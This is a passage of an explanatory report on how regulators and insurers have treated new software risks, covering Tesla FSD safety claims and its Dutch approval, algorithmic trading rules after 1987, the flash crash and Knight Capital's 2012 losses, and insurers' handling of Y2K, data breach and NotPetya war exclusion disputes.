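Tesla's main argument for FSD is that it already prevents crashes. In July 2025 its finance chief called a car on FSD ten times safer, and in November Musk showed shareholders a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes, or about seven times as many miles between crashes. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing.

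Tesla's largest error was to count different kinds of crashes for its own cars and for others. It compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many crashes that require towing never set off an airbag, so the comparison made other cars look worse. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. If the same correction applied to the newer figure, it would fall from seven times to a little over two.

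Even the threefold figure is probably too high. It includes Autopilot, which drivers use on highways, where crashes per mile are far less common than in cities. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from its figures, but drivers use FSD mostly on highways too, according to the company's own data. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average US vehicle, and newer cars of most brands have safety features that older ones lack. Research also shows that drivers often choose not to use driver assistance in difficult traffic. Finally, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from a failing system ten seconds before impact, the crash appears in the federal reports but not in Tesla's rate.

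Some crashes may be missing altogether because Tesla relies on cars to transmit their own data, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. NHTSA's visibility investigation also found that limits in Tesla's internal data could have led the company to under-report crashes during part of the period.

The corrected figures are compatible with FSD having a safety benefit or none, and Tesla keeps the crash data secret. None of this shows that FSD makes driving more dangerous. The figures also come from driving supervised by a human, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a stronger method. It compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the roads they use, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

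### Approval before sale in Europe

European authorities must approve a system before drivers can use it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing against more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). EU law also allows approval of technology that existing rules do not fit if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules would require, much as an applicant does under an FAA special condition. Ford obtained approval this way for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

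RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a review of data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW compared cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, so older cars did not distort the comparison. But the FSD data came from test vehicles, whose drivers may have been more alert than ordinary owners. Outsiders cannot easily judge how RDW allowed for this, because it treats much of the file as commercially sensitive.

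Tesla sent its disputed US safety statistics to the Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). The Dutch regulator, RDW, says it did not rely on Tesla's information alone.

Since approval, RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually for the time being. In June 2026 it stated that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with no "relevant incidents". US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so cars of average US safety would have had a better than 80% chance of covering that distance without a death. The chance would be higher on Dutch roads, which are safer. The record is therefore better evidence against frequent faults than against rare fatal ones.

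Until November 2026, the approved settings allowed the European version of Tesla FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or to drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. RDW then approved Tesla's request to lower the cap to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026).

Other member states can recognise the Dutch approval, and Finland approved the system in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). EU-wide approval needs a majority in a committee of member states. The committee postponed its discussion to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). In Europe, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

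### How insurers price the software

Motor insurers generally treat a crash with Level 2 software engaged as an ordinary claim, because the driver remains responsible. The policy need not mention the software. Lemonade, a US insurer that sells mainly online, says "Traditional insurers treat a Tesla like any other car". Lemonade competes with those insurers and so has an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with the legal position.

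In January 2026 Lemonade began to price the software separately, cutting its per-mile rate by about 50% for miles driven with FSD engaged, first in Arizona and then in Oregon. In some states its customers pay a fixed base rate plus a few cents a mile, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026). The discount applies only to the per-mile part.

Suppose a customer pays a base of $50 a month and 6 cents a mile, and drives 1,000 miles, 600 of them with FSD. Without the discount the bill is $110. With 50% off the FSD miles, the 400 ordinary miles cost $24 and the 600 FSD miles cost $18, so the bill is $92, about 16% less.

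Lemonade says the lower rate reflects "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk" (Bloomberg, *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). Tesla provides the data, having given Lemonade access to vehicle information that the insurer could not get before (Coverager, *Lemonade launches Autonomous Car Insurance*). Lemonade feeds the data into models that distinguish human driving from automated driving (Insurance Journal, *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data*, 2026). Lemonade therefore depends on Tesla, which benefits from the discount, both for the evidence behind it and for knowing each month which miles qualify.

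Comparing the same customer's crash rates with FSD on and off removes differences between drivers and cars, but not between roads. Suppose the software makes no difference to safety, and everyone has 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 in cities. If customers do 80% of their FSD miles on highways, their crash rate with FSD is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 per million miles. If they do only 30% of their other miles there, their rate without it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. FSD then appears to cut crashes by almost half. Lemonade has not shown publicly that its discount accounts for this difference in roads.

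An insurer can profit from such a discount even if the software doesn't make driving safer. If FSD miles are mostly highway miles, they cost less in claims regardless of the software, and Lemonade is right to charge less for them. The discount then reflects the cost of claims accurately, but it isn't evidence that the software is safe. It could also become inaccurate, because it rewards customers for using FSD in city traffic, where they previously preferred to drive themselves.

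Lemonade can check its price against its own claims fairly soon. Suppose its customers would file one claim every 200,000 miles without FSD. If 1,000 of them each drove 10,000 miles with FSD in a year, they would file about 50 claims at the same level of risk, or 25 if the risk were half as large. An insurer could distinguish between those two totals, but it would need far more miles to learn anything about rare, very expensive injuries.

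Software updates make the risk harder to check. Lemonade expects to cut its rates further as Tesla releases new versions of its software, but former Tesla employees told Reuters that each update improved some driving behaviour and made other behaviour worse. A bad update would also reach many insured cars at about the same time, so their losses would no longer be independent.

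## Algorithmic trading

Trading programs can go wrong together because many of them react to the same prices. US authorities first put special limits on such programs after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost more than a fifth of its value in one day. The limits lasted until 2007. After another sudden fall in prices in 2010, the US futures regulator proposed much fuller rules for automated trading but later withdrew the proposal. The EU adopted comparable rules and has kept them.

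### The curbs on program trading

Program trading is the buying or selling of a large basket of stocks at once, usually by computer. One common kind, index arbitrage, exploits gaps between the price of futures on a stock index and the price of the stocks in it. If futures on the S&P 500 index are cheaper than the 500 stocks, a firm buys the futures, sells the stocks and keeps the difference. This keeps prices in the two markets close, but it also quickly spreads heavy selling from futures to stocks.

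The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) responded to the crash with Rule 80A, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, approved in April 1988. The rule restricted certain orders for S&P 500 stocks once the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous day's close. One provision, the "sidecar", delayed program orders for five minutes if futures on the S&P 500 fell 12 points.

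Prices plunged again in October 1989, and the exchange proposed that firms carry out index arbitrage only in a "stabilizing manner" on volatile days. Most of the comment letters asked the SEC to refuse, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, but the rule came to include such a condition, called the "collar". After a sharp fall in the market, a firm doing index arbitrage could sell a stock only at a price that did not push it further down, and after a sharp rise, it could buy only at a price that did not push it further up.

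The restrictions took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, an average of more than once per trading day that year. The exchange attributed the increase to greater volatility, but the fixed trigger must have contributed, because 50 points was about 2.5% of the Dow in the spring of 1988 and only about 0.6% in 1998. In 1999 the SEC let the exchange abolish the sidecar and reset the collar to trigger at a move of about 2%. The collar then took effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined, and 15 times in the first ten months of 2007.

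The exchange abolished the collar in October 2007 and gave its reasons in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). It thought that the collar neither reduced nor increased volatility, and that markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. It added that index arbitrage was by then one of many strategies that might affect volatility. The SEC had said in 1999 that it might "make little sense to single out index arbitrage", and that the restrictions could separate the stock and futures markets.

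The exchange offered no analysis to support its claim about volatility, although the rule had been triggered hundreds of times and must have left plenty of data. It could, for example, have compared days when the market just reached the trigger with days when it just missed it. The SEC waived the usual 30-day delay and invited comments only after the change had taken effect. Firms still had to report their program trading to the exchange after the restriction ended.

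### The flash crash and the market access rule

On 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares and stock index futures collapsed and recovered very quickly in an event now known as the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, the futures regulator, investigated. Their main lesson, which CFTC commissioner Rostin Behnam quoted in a 2020 statement, was that in a stressed market, a program carrying out one large sale can set off extreme price movements, especially if it takes no account of price. Other programs may then respond in ways that leave few willing buyers.

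Prices can collapse even when every trading program follows its instructions correctly. Suppose a program is instructed to sell a fixed share of whatever volume is trading, at any price. Its sales prompt fast-moving firms to trade among themselves, which raises the volume. The program treats the higher volume as a sign that the market can absorb more, so it sells faster and drives prices down further.

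In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which applies to brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. They must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above limits set in advance for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must review those controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their customers', and it applies whether or not a broker uses algorithms.

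### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight's failure took nine years to develop. The firm sent orders to the market through a program called SMARS, which could split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller pieces (child orders).

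1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that told it to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order.
2. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join an NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time.
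4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code in stages but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
5. On 1 August orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and went on sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
6. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers. The flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

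In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into trades in more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million. Its trades also distorted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

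Knight had missed several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any automatic block. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool relied on a person watching a screen, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

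The compliance department had earlier concluded that Knight met the market access rule. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly generated prices from test data. It had fixed that fault without reviewing its controls more widely.

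Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). Like Boeing's authorised staff, Knight's employees had checked their own company's work, and no regulator tested their conclusion until after the loss.

### Regulation Automated Trading

Behnam saw Knight's loss as proof that the flash crash was not a one-off. The CFTC asked for public comment on automated trading in 2013, and in December 2015 it voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading.

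- **Registration.** Certain firms that traded automatically would have to register with the CFTC, even if they held no customers' money and traded only for themselves.
- **Risk controls.** The trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange would each have to check orders before they could trade.
- **Source code.** Registered firms would have to keep the code of their trading programs and show it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena (a formal legal demand for evidence).

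Checking orders at several levels is useful because one level may catch what another misses. If each check misses a tenth of faulty orders, and the misses are independent, one faulty order in 100 gets past two checks and one in 1,000 gets past three. The benefit shrinks if all the levels run much the same test, since an order that gets past one will probably get past the others.

The CFTC received 54 comment letters from exchanges, trade associations, public interest groups and others. The objections covered all three parts, and some commenters opposed detailed uniform rules in general. After a public meeting in June 2016 it received 19 more letters, all expressing concern. In November 2016 it proposed a revised version that had two levels of control, one at the exchange and one at either the trading firm or its broker, and changed the provisions on registration and source code. Another 27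 letters followed, and commenters again complained of overlapping controls, excessive detail and costs out of proportion to the benefits. By contrast, Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaign for stricter financial rules, thought the 2015 version left too much to firms' discretion.

The dispute over source code drew attention away from the part of the proposal that Knight's failure best supports. Reading Knight's new code would probably not have revealed the danger, because the new code worked and the fault lay in one server that still ran the old code. Access to code might have helped a regulator reconstruct events afterwards, but a check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have stopped the losses within minutes.

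### The withdrawal and the three principles

The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two, stating that it had based the proposal on assumptions about how risky automated trading was compared with other electronic trading. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, said the proposal treated automated trading as "inherently riskier than other forms of trading", while he thought the risks that mattered came from electronic trading as a whole. A person who types an extra zero can disrupt a market just as a faulty program can.

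Tarbert also argued that the proposal would have fixed a list of controls as of 2015, even though computers had since become far more powerful and futures trading volume had grown by more than half. He added that exchanges understood their own systems better than the CFTC did. His colleague Brian Quintenz argued that access to code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional, and that exchanges and firms had their own reasons to prevent failures.

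The evidence on relative risk was thin. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), the replacement proposal issued the same day, cited a staff finding that automated trading had grown without a correlated rise in volatility. But a rare malfunction hardly affects average volatility. Knight's lasted 45 minutes, less than one two-thousandth of a year's trading time. The CFTC acknowledged that it wanted to address problems beyond price movements.

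A list of malfunctions also can't show whether programs are riskier than people, because, like NHTSA's crash reports, it gives no rate. The CFTC would have needed the number of disruptions per order for each, weighted by damage, and neither side in the withdrawal vote gave such figures. The comparison mattered more for the proposal's registration requirement than for its checks on orders. Singling out automated firms for registration is justified only if there is reason to think they are different, while checking orders before they trade is worthwhile if faulty orders do enough harm, whoever sends them.

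The replacement rules apply to exchanges and cover all electronic orders, whether a person or a program enters them. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), the final version, gave exchanges until July 2021 to comply with three principles:

1. An exchange must have rules for its traders that are meant to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.
2. It must apply risk controls to every electronic order before the order can trade.
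3. It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

An exchange complies with the first two of the CFTC's Electronic Trading Risk Principles if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed", a standard the CFTC judges objectively. An exchange that has taken reasonable precautions does not violate them just because a disruption occurs.

### The case against the replacement

Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles. He pointed out that the old proposal's rules had filled more than six pages of the official journal, while the replacement was three sentences long. The CFTC had itself said that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks and might not need to do anything more, so Behnam thought the new principles were a box-ticking exercise. But the CFTC had left the key terms undefined and could later interpret them to require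 something else, so exchanges didn't know what the rules would demand.

He also objected to the vote to withdraw a proposal that the commission had once backed unanimously. Commenters had disliked a few of its ideas, and he thought that was a reason to revise the proposal rather than discard all of it.

Dan Berkovitz, the other commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, voted in favour of publishing the new principles for comment. He conceded that parts of the old proposal "may have been a bridge too far", but he wanted controls at several stages in the life of an order, including at the trading firms where orders begin. He warned that with most trading now automated, "inaction is a luxury that we can ill-afford". He later supported the final rule, explaining in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* that he did so chiefly because exchanges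 would have to make rules for the firms that trade on them.

Both sides cited the same incidents. In 2014 the exchange company CME Group fined several firms over their automated systems. One system had sent more than 27,000 messages in under two seconds and knocked out part of the exchange's connection to its customers. In autumn 2019 the volume of messages in one of CME's interest-rate markets rose tenfold, and CME raised its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. In March 2020 a CME exchange fined a firm that had twice slowed the market for others by more than a second. One of those slowdowns began with a fault in the software meant to disconnect the firm after too many cancelled orders.

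The CFTC's majority saw such cases as evidence that exchanges policed their markets well. Behnam agreed that CME had acted properly in 2019, but thought that a federal requirement for message limits could have prevented the episode. The majority has a good point that exchanges are better informed, since they can see a flood of messages as it happens and the CFTC can't. But self-interest is a less reliable safeguard than Quintenz suggested. The risk of a $460 million loss gave Knight a far stronger motive to be careful than a $12 million penalty could, yet it didn't have anyone check the technician's work.

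Exchanges also have mixed motives, since they lose business if their systems fail but earn fees from the firms that trade most. Better Markets and three other commenters on the 2020 proposal argued that exchanges' interests differ from those of a public regulator. Most of the other commenters, including exchanges and trading firms' associations, supported the principles. The CFTC replied that it could enforce broad principles, citing a case it brought in 2019 against a clearing house (a company that guarantees trades) for inadequate risk policies.

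### What the CFTC never gained

In 2020 the CFTC chose not to adopt a proposal that would have given it a register of automated trading firms and access to their code on request. The proposal had never taken effect, so the CFTC gave up no existing power. It can still get code by subpoena, but it must first have a reason to ask.

Even without a register, CFTC staff can track the share of futures trading identified as automated or manual. The lack of a register matters more for supervising firms that trade only for themselves. The CFTC had wanted to supervise these firms directly, but it now depends mainly on exchanges to set conditions for them. Since 2002 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, has also required members that use automated order-routing systems to follow its guidance on testing and capacity.

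Exchanges became legally responsible for much of what they were already doing. CME, for example, already required the member firms that process customers' trades to set maximum order sizes for individual customers. It also offered a "kill switch" that cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

A malfunction counts as a reportable disruption only if it significantly affects the exchange or other people's ability to trade or manage risk. An exchange need not tell the CFTC about a program that runs out of control but is stopped in time, or one that loses its owner a large sum without hindering anyone else. Such incidents could reveal a common fault before it does wider damage, as minor crashes can with driver assistance.

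### The European rules

The EU places duties on firms that trade by algorithm. These duties come from MiFID II, the main EU law on investment markets, which has applied since 2018, and from a detailed standard called RTS 6. Each firm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of any trading venue where it trades this way.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer decides any feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, other than where to send it. This applies even if a trader approves each order. Software that only suggests an investment falls outside the definition if the execution is not algorithmic.

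Firms must test their algorithms before using them and again after any material change. Their systems must be able to handle twice the peak volume of the previous six months. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls must check its price, value and size, limit the number of messages, and stop a strategy that keeps repeating the same trade. Traders may not override these blocks on their own authority. The draft standard, *RTS 6* (2015), also provided for a kill function to withdraw some or all of a firm's orders. The firm must assess its own compliance each year, article by article.

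| | US futures since 2021 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses algorithms | No register of firms | Firms notify regulators |
| Checks before an order trades | Exchanges must apply them to all electronic orders | Each firm using algorithms must also run its own |
| Testing | Exchanges decide what to require | Required before use and after material changes |
| Emergency stop | CME and others provide tools | Firms must have their own |
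| Regular review | The CFTC examines exchanges | Firms also assess themselves every year |

Several of these duties address what went wrong at Knight. Retesting after a material change might have exposed the broken counter in 2005, and a limit on repeated trades could have stopped Power Peg even after the server error. But Knight was already breaking the US rule that applied to it, so it might have neglected these duties too.

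European experience supports that caution. In 2022 a sudden crash hit Nordic stock markets even though the special rules were in force. In 2024 national regulators examined firms' controls and found that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to ESMA. Firms also disagreed about what counted as one strategy. A firm that treats trading in many markets as a single strategy can test too little. When a firm claims to have thousands of strategies, supervisors can't easily tell which one caused a problem.

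The European regime has also become less special. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, so rules written for algorithmic trading cover most of the professional market. It also expects firms that trade without algorithms to have controls against erroneous orders, under general rules on how firms organise themselves. The NYSE and the CFTC had treated the spread of automation as a reason to stop singling it out, whereas in the EU it brought the rules for algorithms close to the ordinary rules for everyone.

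### AI in trading

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA considers an AI system that sets any feature of an order to be subject to the same duties as other algorithms. It lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes that may call for retesting, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Retesting after changes is hard to apply to a program that adapts continually, because there may be no single update that triggers a test.

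Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work, so ESMA expects the firm to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must be able to switch it off without the supplier's consent. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI used for algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding.

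In the United States, the CFTC is again considering whether some trading software needs its own rules. In March 2026 its new chairman, Michael Selig, set up a task force to help write a framework for several new technologies, including AI and autonomous systems (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Chairman Selig Announces Formation Of New Innovation Task Force*, 2026). In May he said that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). He also thought that algorithms for trading or financial advice would need guardrails, although he did not want to stifle innovation (Risk.net, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

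In October CFTC Chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach to finance conducted by AI agents and asked the industry for its views (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). On 28 October the CFTC held a public forum on whether and how its existing rules apply when such agents trade on someone's behalf (EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026)). There Selig described a refrigerator that earns money for its owner by committing cryptocurrency to a blockchain network, and asked who would be accountable for what such software does (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026)).

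## How insurers handled computer and data losses

Most regulators decided how to treat new software when it appeared or soon after it caused trouble. Insurers, however, had often given computer losses silent cover for years, because businesses installed computers while their policies stayed the same. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate policies that covered some of the excluded losses.

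An ordinary property policy pays for damage to a business's own buildings and equipment, and often for income lost during repairs. An ordinary general liability policy pays when other people claim compensation from the business for injury or damage.

It was unclear how much computer risk these policies covered. Liability policies paid for damage to "tangible property", which may or may not have included data. *Tangible Cash for an Intangible Loss* (Bodden, 2005) found that courts tended to refuse cover for the lost data itself, but that some customers won by claiming for the loss of use of the hardware. Property policies raised a similar question. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona had to consider whether losing data could be "physical loss or damage" (Love and Ketchen, 2010, *Emerging Law on Electronic Data Insurance*).

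### The year 2000

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Insurers argued that such losses were not accidents, because a business could fix its computers in advance and leaving them alone was a choice. FindLaw's *The Insurance Industry Responds to the Year 2000 Threat* compares such a business to a homeowner in Alaska who leaves an outdoor pool full over the winter and then claims for the damage when it freezes. Insurers could not be sure that courts would agree, and many added explicit exclusions.

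Insurance Services Office (ISO), a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, drafted several year 2000 exclusions. One liability endorsement, *Exclusion* (1997), removed cover for injury or damage from a firm's products or finished work if a computer or chip, whoever owned it, could not handle the year 2000. It also removed cover for advice and repairs meant to fix the problem, so firms hired to do that work lost liability cover for it.

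The exclusions could leave a loss that no insurer covered. In FindLaw's example, a date fault switches off a rented industrial freezer where a grocer keeps food. The grocer's property policy excludes the loss. The grocer sues the storage company, whose liability policy excludes it too.

State insurance regulators, who approve much of the wording that US insurers use, accepted the property exclusions more readily than the liability ones. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) barred insurers from adding liability exclusions to every policy. Insurers had to assess each customer and were not supposed to apply the exclusion to one that had shown its systems were ready. The department also urged insurers to sell limited cover back at a reasonable price and hinted at legislation if they did not. ISO also had wording for this limited cover.

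Texas was stricter than most states on property insurance. According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998), the department had not accepted ISO's Year 2000 exclusion for commercial property, and it required insurers that wrote their own exclusions to keep covering losses from causes the policy already insured. If a date fault led to a fire, for example, the insurer would presumably still have to pay for the fire damage.

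In this case the regulators defended routine treatment of the risk against insurers who wanted to exclude it. The Kansas rule also rewarded firms for fixing their computers, which a blanket exclusion would not have done. Missouri's regulator declared its bulletin on the subject obsolete from October 2000, but the property policies that covered the drug maker Merck in 2017 still contained an exclusion for date recognition.

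### Data in the standard liability policy

*The 2001 ISO CGL Revision*, from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, explains that when ISO revised its standard liability policy in 2001, it mostly applied the existing rules for advertising and publishing to websites. An online banner, for example, was treated as an ordinary advertisement. For data, however, ISO added "electronic data is not tangible property" to the definition of property damage. A business that destroyed a customer's electronic records could therefore no longer claim that it had damaged property.

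In 2004 ISO added an exclusion for damages arising from losing, corrupting or being unable to access electronic data. IRMI's *The 2004 ISO CGL Policy* questioned whether this removed any coverage that the 2001 sentence had left. One possibility was coverage for loss of use of hardware, which some customers had won under the older wording. ISO also introduced a separate form that insured data losses, defined in the same terms as the exclusion, so customers could buy back roughly what the standard policy had stopped covering. In 2013 ISO narrowed the exclusion so that it no longer applied to bodily injury, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013).

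Liability policies also covered publishing material that violated someone's privacy, and it was arguable whether this included a theft of customer records. After hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation services in April 2011, Sony asked its liability insurer, Zurich American, to defend it against the resulting lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Zurich Not Obligated to Defend Sony Units in Data Breach Litigation* (2014) reports that a New York trial court ruled in February 2014 that Zurich had no duty to do so.

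In May 2014, ISO introduced three endorsements that excluded claims over the disclosure of confidential or personal information. The two broader ones also excluded the cost of notifying the people affected and monitoring their credit. An ISO official told Insurance Journal (2014) that ISO had not necessarily considered such claims when it developed the liability policy, because hacking was not prevalent then. By mid-June the endorsements were available in 53 of 54 US jurisdictions.

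Insurers did not have to use ISO's data-breach exclusions, and ISO could not say how many did, so the change is hard to trace. When FDA reclassifies a device type, it publishes an order on a known date. By contrast, thousands of insurance customers may have lost cover for data breaches at different renewals, or kept it, depending on their insurer. ISO also made its generative-AI exclusions optional in 2026.

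### A separate product

Some insurers began selling dedicated policies before most of these exclusions existed. Around 1995, Steven Haase, an insurance agent in Atlanta, saw businesses moving onto the internet and worried about his clients, who included the inventor of online banking, according to Insurance Journal's *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (2018). The first policies followed in about 1997.

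Insurers disagreed about what these policies were for. According to *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024), an executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online, while one at AIG wanted to cover income lost when attackers flooded a website with traffic. AIG arrived at a price for that cover, which its executive later called "a complete guess", by comparing an attack with a fire and asking technology managers how the two would differ in frequency and recovery time.

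Early cover for computer and data losses was based on guesswork, but it was profitable. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of cover around the turn of the century with a loss ratio of 11%, meaning claims cost 11 cents for each dollar of premium. Other insurers entered the market with little or no claims history. One told regulators that it had not had a claim in three years. Insurers tended to find such records encouraging, but losses came later.

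From 2007 to 2017 these policies mainly covered data breaches at large companies. Those companies wanted more cover than one insurer would sell, so several insurers each covered part of the possible loss. The retailer Target had put together $100 million of cover before its 2013 breach, and some insurers had refused to sell it more. In 2014 businesses could often get no more than about $250 million in cover.

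### Merck and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through Merck's network. Attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Merck and other firms used to send tax data to Ukraine's government. They hid the malware in M.E.Doc's updates, which a Merck server in Ukraine collected automatically. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision of the New Jersey Appellate Division, reports that NotPetya infected about 10,000 Merck machines in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. It encrypted their data and displayed a ransom demand. The attack disrupted Merck's factories, research and sales, and Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion.

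Merck claimed under 26 "all risks" property insurance policies, which cover any cause of loss that they do not exclude. Together they provided up to $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. That limit was about seven times the most that many businesses could get in separate cyber cover three years earlier. The policies stated that physical damage included the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and software, so their cover for corrupted data was affirmative. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, describes them as expressly covering cyber losses. The policies did not mention cyberattacks by governments.

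Merck's insurance policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very probably launched the NotPetya malware, and most of the insurers refused to pay. Merck sued more than 30 of them.

The insurers accepted that the word "warlike" in the war exclusion might not fit the NotPetya attack. They relied instead on "hostile", which they read as covering anything a government does out of ill will or a desire to harm. AIG's lawyer told the appeal judges that the exclusion was tailor-made for acts of war by a nation state, according to *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (2023).

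Merck won at trial in December 2021 and on appeal in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the insurer must prove that one applies. The appeal judges held that "hostile or warlike action" required military action. They reviewed about a century of cases and found that courts had applied similar wording only during a war or a concerted military operation. One court had applied it when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War and burned it down. Another had refused to apply it when hijackers blew up an empty Pan Am airliner. An attack that spread through accounting software to companies outside any conflict was further from war than any case insurers had won.

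The trial judge also pointed out that insurers knew governments carried out cyberattacks but had left the wording almost unchanged for years, so Merck was entitled to assume that the wording meant traditional warfare.

The insurers had a reasonable economic argument. In an earlier New Jersey decision, the court had explained that war exclusions exist because the risks of war are impossible to evaluate. A government's malware that reaches at least 64 countries is hard to price for similar reasons, and it hits many customers at once. These are reasons to write a new exclusion, but the policies Merck had bought contained the old one.

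The judges did not decide who launched NotPetya, and they declined to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Many insurers had already settled, and the eight remaining disputed about $700 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover. In January 2024 the parties agreed to end the case, according to an order in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2024), so the Supreme Court of New Jersey, the state's highest court, never ruled on the exclusion.

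### What Lloyd's required

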